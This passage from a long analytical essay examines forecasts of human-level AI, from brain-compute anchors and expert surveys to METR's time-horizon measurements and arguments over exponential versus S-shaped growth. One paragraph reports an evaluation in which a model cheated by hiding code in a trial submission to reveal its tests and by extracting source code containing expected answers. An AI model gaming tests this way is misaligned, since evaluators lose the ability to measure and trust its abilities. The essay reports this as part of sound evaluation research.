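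### Why matching hardware is not enough

In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so ordinary laboratories could afford hardware within Carlsmith's range. The chip could not do what a brain does, because nobody had written the necessary program. Bostrom had expected neuroscience to supply one, and made "a wild guess" that researchers would understand the brain's learning rules well enough by 2012. Developers instead train today's networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Bostrom had considered this method, but thought it scaled badly and knew it was biologically unrealistic.

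The hardware also needs enough memory. Moravec estimated that a brain stores 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times the capacity of the larger version of the 2020 chip. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store his simulated brain's connections and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

Training can produce software that nobody knows how to write, but it takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that labels photographs. It uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one image, but its developers used about 10<sup>19</sup> to train it, a billion times as much. Training takes more because it runs the network so many times. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, played about five million games against itself. A computer big enough to run a human-level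 program may therefore be far too small to train one. Moravec foresaw part of this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, training programs that manufacturers would then copy into many robots.

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, centred her forecast in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) on training. She first used brain estimates to guess how much compute a sufficiently capable model would need to run, then compared several biological "anchors" for the compute needed to train it. The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if it performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 30 years (about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds). The highest is all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution,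 about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which are based on how the training needs of neural networks grow with their size. Finally, she projected when someone could afford each amount, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets, and combined the results.

Her median was 2052 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she now thought less capable systems might be enough if they could automate AI research, since they could then develop whatever was still missing.

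Cotra's highest anchor is seventeen powers of ten above her lowest, so the uncertainty about training is much larger than the uncertainty about the brain. The lowest anchor has already failed as a prediction. Google used about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its language model PaLM in 2022, more than the thirty-year figure, and PaLM could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. The result shows that models trained with 2022 methods learned less from each operation than people do, but it doesn't show how much compute would have been enough.

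### The dates that have passed

| Forecast | Date | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1983–2003 | No such machine existed |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer with 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second | 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> in 2005 |
| Bostrom: enough knowledge of how brains learn to build on | 2012 | Neuroscience had not supplied it |
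| Bostrom: a supercomputer with 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second | 2015–2024 | Fugaku had passed it by 2020 |
| Kurzweil: 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2020 | $1,000 bought about 10<sup>13</sup> |

Bostrom's hardware dates were good. Kurzweil's was too early, since the hardware cost about 1,000 times more at that date than he predicted, if his calculations are comparable to FLOP. Moravec expected a home computer costing about $1,000 to reach 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second before 2030. That still looks reasonable, because $1,000 buys about that much in 2026 if compute per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year since 2020.

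The forecasts were much worse at predicting what AI would be able to do with that hardware. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Moravec had attributed earlier failures to AI researchers' slow computers. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but falling budgets kept AI researchers on machines of about a million instructions per second. This may explain why Good's forecast failed, since its central date came just after those thirty years. Limited access to hardware also partly explains the lack of a breakthrough by 2005, since the owners of such supercomputers had other uses for them, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get comparable machines. But when those ten years ended in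 2015, the best networks could rival people at labelling photographs and were nowhere near human level across most tasks.

Moravec's broader claim, that AI improves as fast as its researchers get better hardware, has held up well. The advances of the past decade came with enormous growth in training compute. But his method fails because knowing how much computation a brain performs is not enough to work out how much a developer needs to produce an equally capable machine.

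### Twenty years away since 1960

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still cannot do so, 46 years after his deadline.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates lay 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. If forecasters answer "twenty years" whenever they are asked, their answers don't track the state of the technology. The extrapolation argument also arrives at about twenty years, in the middle of this cluster, which is a reason to ask how its defenders chose the number.

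However, the record of failed forecasts provides very little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Until it does, we can score only forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those must be wrong. The list of failures in 2026 would look the same whether the first human-level machine were going to arrive in 2030 or in 2300.

The failed forecasts are better evidence about the methods that produced them and how much confidence those methods deserve. Good's margin of ten years was much too narrow, and anyone who reasons as he did should use a wider one. An old failure counts against a new forecast only to the extent that the new forecast repeats the old reasoning. A forecast that infers human-level machines directly from brain-sized hardware repeats nearly all of it, while one that extrapolates measured performance on real tasks repeats much less, although it may have other faults.

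Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check hundreds of forecasts a year against the weather. Forecasts of smaller AI advances can partly fill this gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that included such forecasts. The researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of several specific tasks by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help.

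Recent expert forecasts of events like these have tended to be too cautious. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. Making every forecast more cautious because those of the 1960s were too optimistic would therefore make some current forecasts less accurate.

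### What current forecasts predict

Published forecasts for human-level AI now range from the late 2020s to the end of the century. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in journals since 2016. It mainly asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, it is now 2042. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of rapid progress. *Thousands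 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* implies the 2060 date for the 2022 survey, but Portfolio gives 2059.

Over eight years, the expected date in these surveys moved 19 years earlier, and the remaining wait fell from 45 years to 18. If the date were "always twenty years away", it would instead have moved a year later every year. But 18 years is within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, and if the next few surveys also give a wait of about 18 years, there will again be reason to suspect that pattern.

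The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the June 2026 update, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), and the chance would not reach 50% until after that year.

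Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, predict when AI will pass two sets of tests. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in school mathematics and learn an old video game with limited practice. For the "first general AI system", the requirements include a harder Turing test and assembling a complicated model car, which requires a robot. In July 2026, the pooled forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

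The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, appears in March 2027 and speeds up AI research until other abilities follow. The group considered the scenario plausible, but its members' median forecasts at the time were somewhat later, and they have revised them more than once since.

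In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of existing by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it about as likely as not that another ten years or more will then pass before AI is actually doing even half of those jobs.

| Forecaster | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
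| Metaculus | One system passes four tests of language, mathematics and game playing | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including robotic assembly | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
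| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply | 2098 |

### How wording moves the date

The two AI Impacts dates in the table are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but researchers put it 56 years later.

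Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in the 2023 survey, which was even larger, to economics, because full automation requires adoption as well as ability. AI Impacts' definition does not support this explanation, since it refers to when machines *could be built* to do the work. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey find the size of the gap unclear. Respondents may think of problems on a screen when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

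Even with a single definition, the form of the question affects the estimates. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which an event will have a given probability, and others for the probability that it will have happened by a given year. Anyone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much less precise than 2047, the headline figure from the 2023 survey, but it represents what respondents think more fairly.

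Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions ask what share of its expert panel will later judge that a scenario has come true. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, then corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, which is different from giving the scenario a 23% chance. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

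Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey, and about one in ten people responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the opposite worry, that the 2023 edition may have leaned towards an alarmist view, though the article is mainly about the question on human extinction.

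A small poll from October 2026 shows how much a looser definition of AGI can change researchers' answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers that defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training. On this definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 3.9% said it cannot be built. Yet 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

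According to the extrapolation argument, machines will reach human-level abstraction within about twenty years, or by about 2046. Researchers whom AI Impacts asked about tasks would think it slightly more likely than not that machines will do everything better than workers by then, while those it asked about occupations would think it unlikely. None of these forecasts is about abstraction alone. A machine that outperformed people at every task would have to form new concepts, since some people's work requires it, but a system could pass Metaculus's tests using concepts that people had supplied.

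### Whether researchers expect a ceiling

Bostrom expected machines to move quickly past human level. He argued that even if nobody improved the software, a human-level machine would think four times as fast after three years if hardware speed doubled every 18 months. He called a mind with human abilities and much greater speed a "weak superintelligence". He also thought machines might copy skills from one another, which people cannot do.

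AI Impacts has asked researchers what would follow high-level machine intelligence. Anyone who gives a date for it has already accepted that machines will do better than human workers, so the informative question is how much better. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of that point. The median respondent also gave about even odds that an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, is broadly correct.

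Someone convinced of a ceiling near human level would have answered the first question with a number close to zero. At least half of the respondents answered 60% or more, so firm believers in a ceiling must be a minority. The remaining 40% includes the possibility that machines will far surpass people, but only after more than thirty years, so it doesn't measure belief in a ceiling. The answers also don't show which kind of ceiling the optimists reject. Machines could be vastly better at every profession just by being faster and more numerous, which would be consistent with David Deutsch's view that no kind of thought is beyond people.

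More recent interviews suggest that the disagreement is now mostly about pace. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics do not, but their money and careers also depend on rapid progress, so the difference could reflect better information or wishful thinking.

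## Extrapolating from measured performance

Most arguments about the pace of AI now start from how models perform on tests, not from the size of the brain. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. Horizons have grown quickly and fairly steadily since 2019, so forecasters extend the trend to predict when models will complete tasks that take people a month or a year.

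This avoids the weakest step in Moravec's reasoning, which is guessing how much computation a given ability requires. But the forecast can only be as good as METR's choice of tasks and its figures for how long people take to do them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial program run thirty times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours.

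To get these times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and records how long they take. For each task, it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. If nobody has completed a task, an expert estimates how long it would take.

Each model then attempts every task several times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

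*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's results imply that *h* is about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and 80% on a 70-minute task.

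METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. The table shows how far the leading models have come since GPT-4.

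| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from a January 2026 post in which METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a software mistake that had penalised steep curves. This had made the fitted curves too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. METR (2026) reports that the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

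The growth rate depends on the starting year. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. METR's fit to a later set of 26 models, reported on Dror Poleg's dashboard of economic and technological trends, is almost the same, at about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. The 89-day estimate is the least certain because it comes from the fewest models.

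Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every 207 days. At that rate, it would have grown from o3's two hours in April 2025 to about five and a half hours by February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours. The margin of error is wide, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, their forecast seems to have underestimated progress, whereas the brain-based forecasts predicted human-level machines far too early.

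In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

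### Too few long tasks

In the spring of 2026, the best models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR then had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five took 16 hours or more. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The uncertainty is large even below 16 hours. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

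The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. When it compared such estimates with real timings on other tasks, it concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to end up among the longest. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although it couldn't rule out no reduction or one of 60%.

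With so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Oddly, occasional failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

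Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon almost impossible to measure. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

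At METR's growth rates, going from 11 to 270 hours would take between one and two and a half years. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test scores and the long-term trend. That may well be right, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, the result cannot also be evidence for the trend.

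METR's main defence is that the trend is much more reliable than any one horizon. For instance, an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. Systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to better professionals. If so, it would have underestimated the length of hard tasks more than that of easy ones, and the true growth rate could differ.

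### Extending the line to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log<sub>2</sub>(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4.

Multiplying by each doubling time gives the date, counted from the model's release in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 1.8 | Late 2027 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 2.6 | Autumn 2028 |
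| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 4.0 | Early 2030 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working year in the same way. It stresses that this is an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI products will replace people.

For a working month of 167 hours, the same calculation gives dates between early 2027 and early 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for this milestone was mid-2029. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating a similar milestone as a warning sign, with governments revising plans that assume AGI is far off if AI can complete several-week software projects unaided.

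The dates are not very sensitive to the starting point. Using the 7-hour figure for Opus 4.6 delays them by two to five months, and a true horizon one-tenth of METR's estimate would delay them by ten months to two years. The extrapolation argument allows about twenty years, so it would still hold if growth slowed to one doubling every 2.7 years, a fifth of the slowest rate in the table. The dates assume that growth continues, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which would flatten.

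A less obvious assumption is that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this assumption fails for part of METR's existing scale. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

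Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of each model's underlying ability, suitably rescaled, followed METR's line almost exactly. They are concerned about the range beyond 30 hours, where the collection they studied has no tasks. Models could reach a 2,000-hour horizon sooner than the table suggests if tasks of that length are little harder for AI than 30-hour ones, or much later if difficulty rises steeply after the first week.

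### Reliability

An assistant that fails half the time is of limited use, and the horizon is shorter when METR requires 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter, at 70 minutes compared with 12 hours. Going from 70 minutes to a working year would take 10.7 doublings, or between 2.6 and 5.8 years, if the two horizons grow at the same rate, as they did in the original data.

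METR (2026) says that some work is worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. Nobody has measured horizons at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model could not score 99%.

The formula puts Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds, though the curve is least trustworthy at such extremes. Getting from 20 seconds to 2,000 hours would take about 18.5 doublings, or between four and a half and ten years. Requiring high reliability would therefore delay the date by years rather than decades, if 99% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. METR expects them to, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, but rare and varied mistakes could be harder to remove than common ones.

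A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running it again would help only with the inconsistent group. The tasks it always fails may need an ability it lacks, and we can't tell from a longer average horizon alone whether a new model has gained that ability or only become more consistent on the other tasks.

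People are not perfectly reliable on these tasks either. In METR's original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded (51%). METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to their ability, so this is not a fair estimate of what they can do. Still, 99% reliability should not be the standard for human-level AI without evidence that people meet it.

### Tidy tasks and real work

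METR's chart compares AI with skilled professionals who are new to the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, which is a lower standard than experts who already know it. When METR used problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio applied generally, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take an insider between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

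Real work is also messier. The goal may be vague, other people may change the situation, and no program can check whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of this kind and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. However, performance on the two groups improved at similar rates, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

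Other kinds of work can have very different horizons. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that models can fail at simple spatial reasoning yet quickly finish some jobs that would take people an extremely long time. The time a task takes people is a convenient common unit, but an imperfect guide to how hard the task will be for a machine.

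Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these differences make the forecasts badly misleading. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which shows much shorter horizons on real research tasks than on benchmarks. He also claims the gap is widening. The horizon at 80% success for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend.

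METR agrees with much of this. In a January post, it warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, and that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. Naam's claim about the growth rate is the more serious challenge, because a large but constant gap would delay the forecast by only a few years. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a slower trend, particularly since the mix of tasks people give to AI can change as the models improve. But the data come from the kind of work the forecasts are supposed to cover, and several more periods with the same result would be hard to dismiss.

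### Where human level would be on the chart

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different tests. The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values whose differences best predict the scores. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, its ability matches the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one has an ability between their difficulties. Because some models have taken both benchmarks, the method can place the two on the same scale, and it can score a new model that hasn't taken every test.

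The index can still track progress after any one benchmark has become too easy, so it is useful for comparing rates of improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR study that used Anthropic's version of the index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

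However, the index does not include a score for human level. The statistics determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so Epoch AI could add 100 points to every score without changing any prediction. A straight line through the scores shows that models are improving, but not how far they are from human level. Testing people on the same benchmarks would provide a human score, but that score would depend on which people took the tests. It would also depend on which benchmarks the index contained, because people and models have different strengths.

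Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in hours of human work, but they have no obvious threshold for human-level ability either, and one month and one year are both arbitrary choices. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system better than most knowledgeable people at any month-long task could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. They noted that their forecast covered only software tasks.

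Another argument is that no finite time horizon counts as human level. People can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so a machine that matched them would have an infinite horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially as machines approached human level. In its January post, METR considers the argument plausible but warns that there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about this speed-up can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

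### Whether a year-long task requires abstraction

METR does not count a set of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share the work. In a long task, later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed, as when each repair to a complicated program exposes a new fault. A system that completed a year of such work would almost certainly have to draw general lessons from the early months and apply them to later problems that looked different, which would be good evidence of abstraction in Mitchell's sense.

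A 50% horizon of a year would be weaker evidence of concept formation. Rewriting a bank's software in a modern programming language might take an engineer a year using only concepts already in textbooks. Working out why an experiment contradicts accepted theory might also take a year but require a new concept. A model that always succeeded at projects like the software rewrite and always failed at projects like explaining the experiment could have a 50% horizon of a year.

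METR's November tests bear on this more directly. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and how to tell whether a system has it. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and staff who design evaluations for a living may set a high standard, but the results fit what is known about training. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

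## Whether the growth can last twenty years

METR has about seven years of data, and the extrapolation argument depends on growth continuing long enough to reach human level within about twenty more. These data can't show whether it will, because many processes grow exponentially before leveling off. The cost of sustaining the growth is better evidence.

### Why the bend is hard to see coming

In exponential growth, a quantity *A* grows at a rate proportional to its size, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that such growth often turns out to be the beginning of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that bends and flattens. One extra term makes the difference:

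d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *K* is the height of the plateau. While *A* is 1% of *K*, the extra term slows growth by 1%, too little to notice. When *A* reaches half of *K*, the curve passes its inflection point and stops getting steeper. The table compares the sigmoid with the exponential it resembled at the start, with both heights as a share of the plateau.

| Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|
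| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 1,000% | 91% |

At its inflection point, the sigmoid is only one doubling below the exponential. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from under 3 hours to over 12, which covers two doublings, so time horizons could be halfway to a plateau without anyone being able to tell. But if the exponential doubles every 131 days, it will be eleven times as high as the sigmoid about fourteen months after the inflection point.

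### A rival curve for METR's data

Kwa and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to their time horizons and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues did the same in February 2026 with METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025, and found an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a model that explains why growth might have looked exponential until then. It treats a language model's horizon *h* as the product of two technologies:

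*h* = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × *b* × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × *r*)

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the benefit of training it to reason at length, and the two *γ* values set how much each contributes. For models without such training, *r* is zero. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the total can keep rising when only one of them is still growing. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, and training models to reason became the main driver from late 2024.

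The model needs a rule, called a link function, for how *b* and *r* change over time. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials and B-splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces), then measured each version's error on the horizons it had been fitted to.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 |
| Two-part model, B-splines | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |
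| METR's single exponential | 340 |
| Single sigmoid | 27 |

The single sigmoid's lower error is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error. METR minimises error on a logarithmic scale, where missing by a factor of two counts the same for any horizon. Without logarithms, the newest models dominate the result because their horizons are longer. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 225, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half gives 4.

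The two-part exponential model's error is also suspiciously large, at eight times that of METR's curve. The model becomes a single exponential if *γ*<sub>2</sub> is zero, so it could have fitted just as well. The difference must come from the fitting method, which may also explain other differences in the table.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They had too few AI models to hold some back for testing, their own statistical model has more parameters than METR's, and nobody has confirmed that base ability and reasoning multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that the data don't rule out.

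Results from later models are evidence against the single sigmoid, which has its inflection point in June 2025. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released shortly before then, had a horizon of 2 hours, and GPT-5, released shortly after, had one of 3.6 hours, so the curve should level off at roughly 4 to 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in April. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks, and Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about 7 hours when the public tasks are excluded. But the plateau would have to be at least twice as high as predicted to fit Mythos Preview.

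The two-part model is harder to test. It puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast diverges from METR's only after early July 2026. METR's November update reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau that summer, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Ge and colleagues could reply that a new breakthrough had occurred, since their model predicts a plateau only without one. The disagreement would then be about whether developers can keep finding breakthroughs and paying for the compute to exploit them.

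### How fast the inputs have grown

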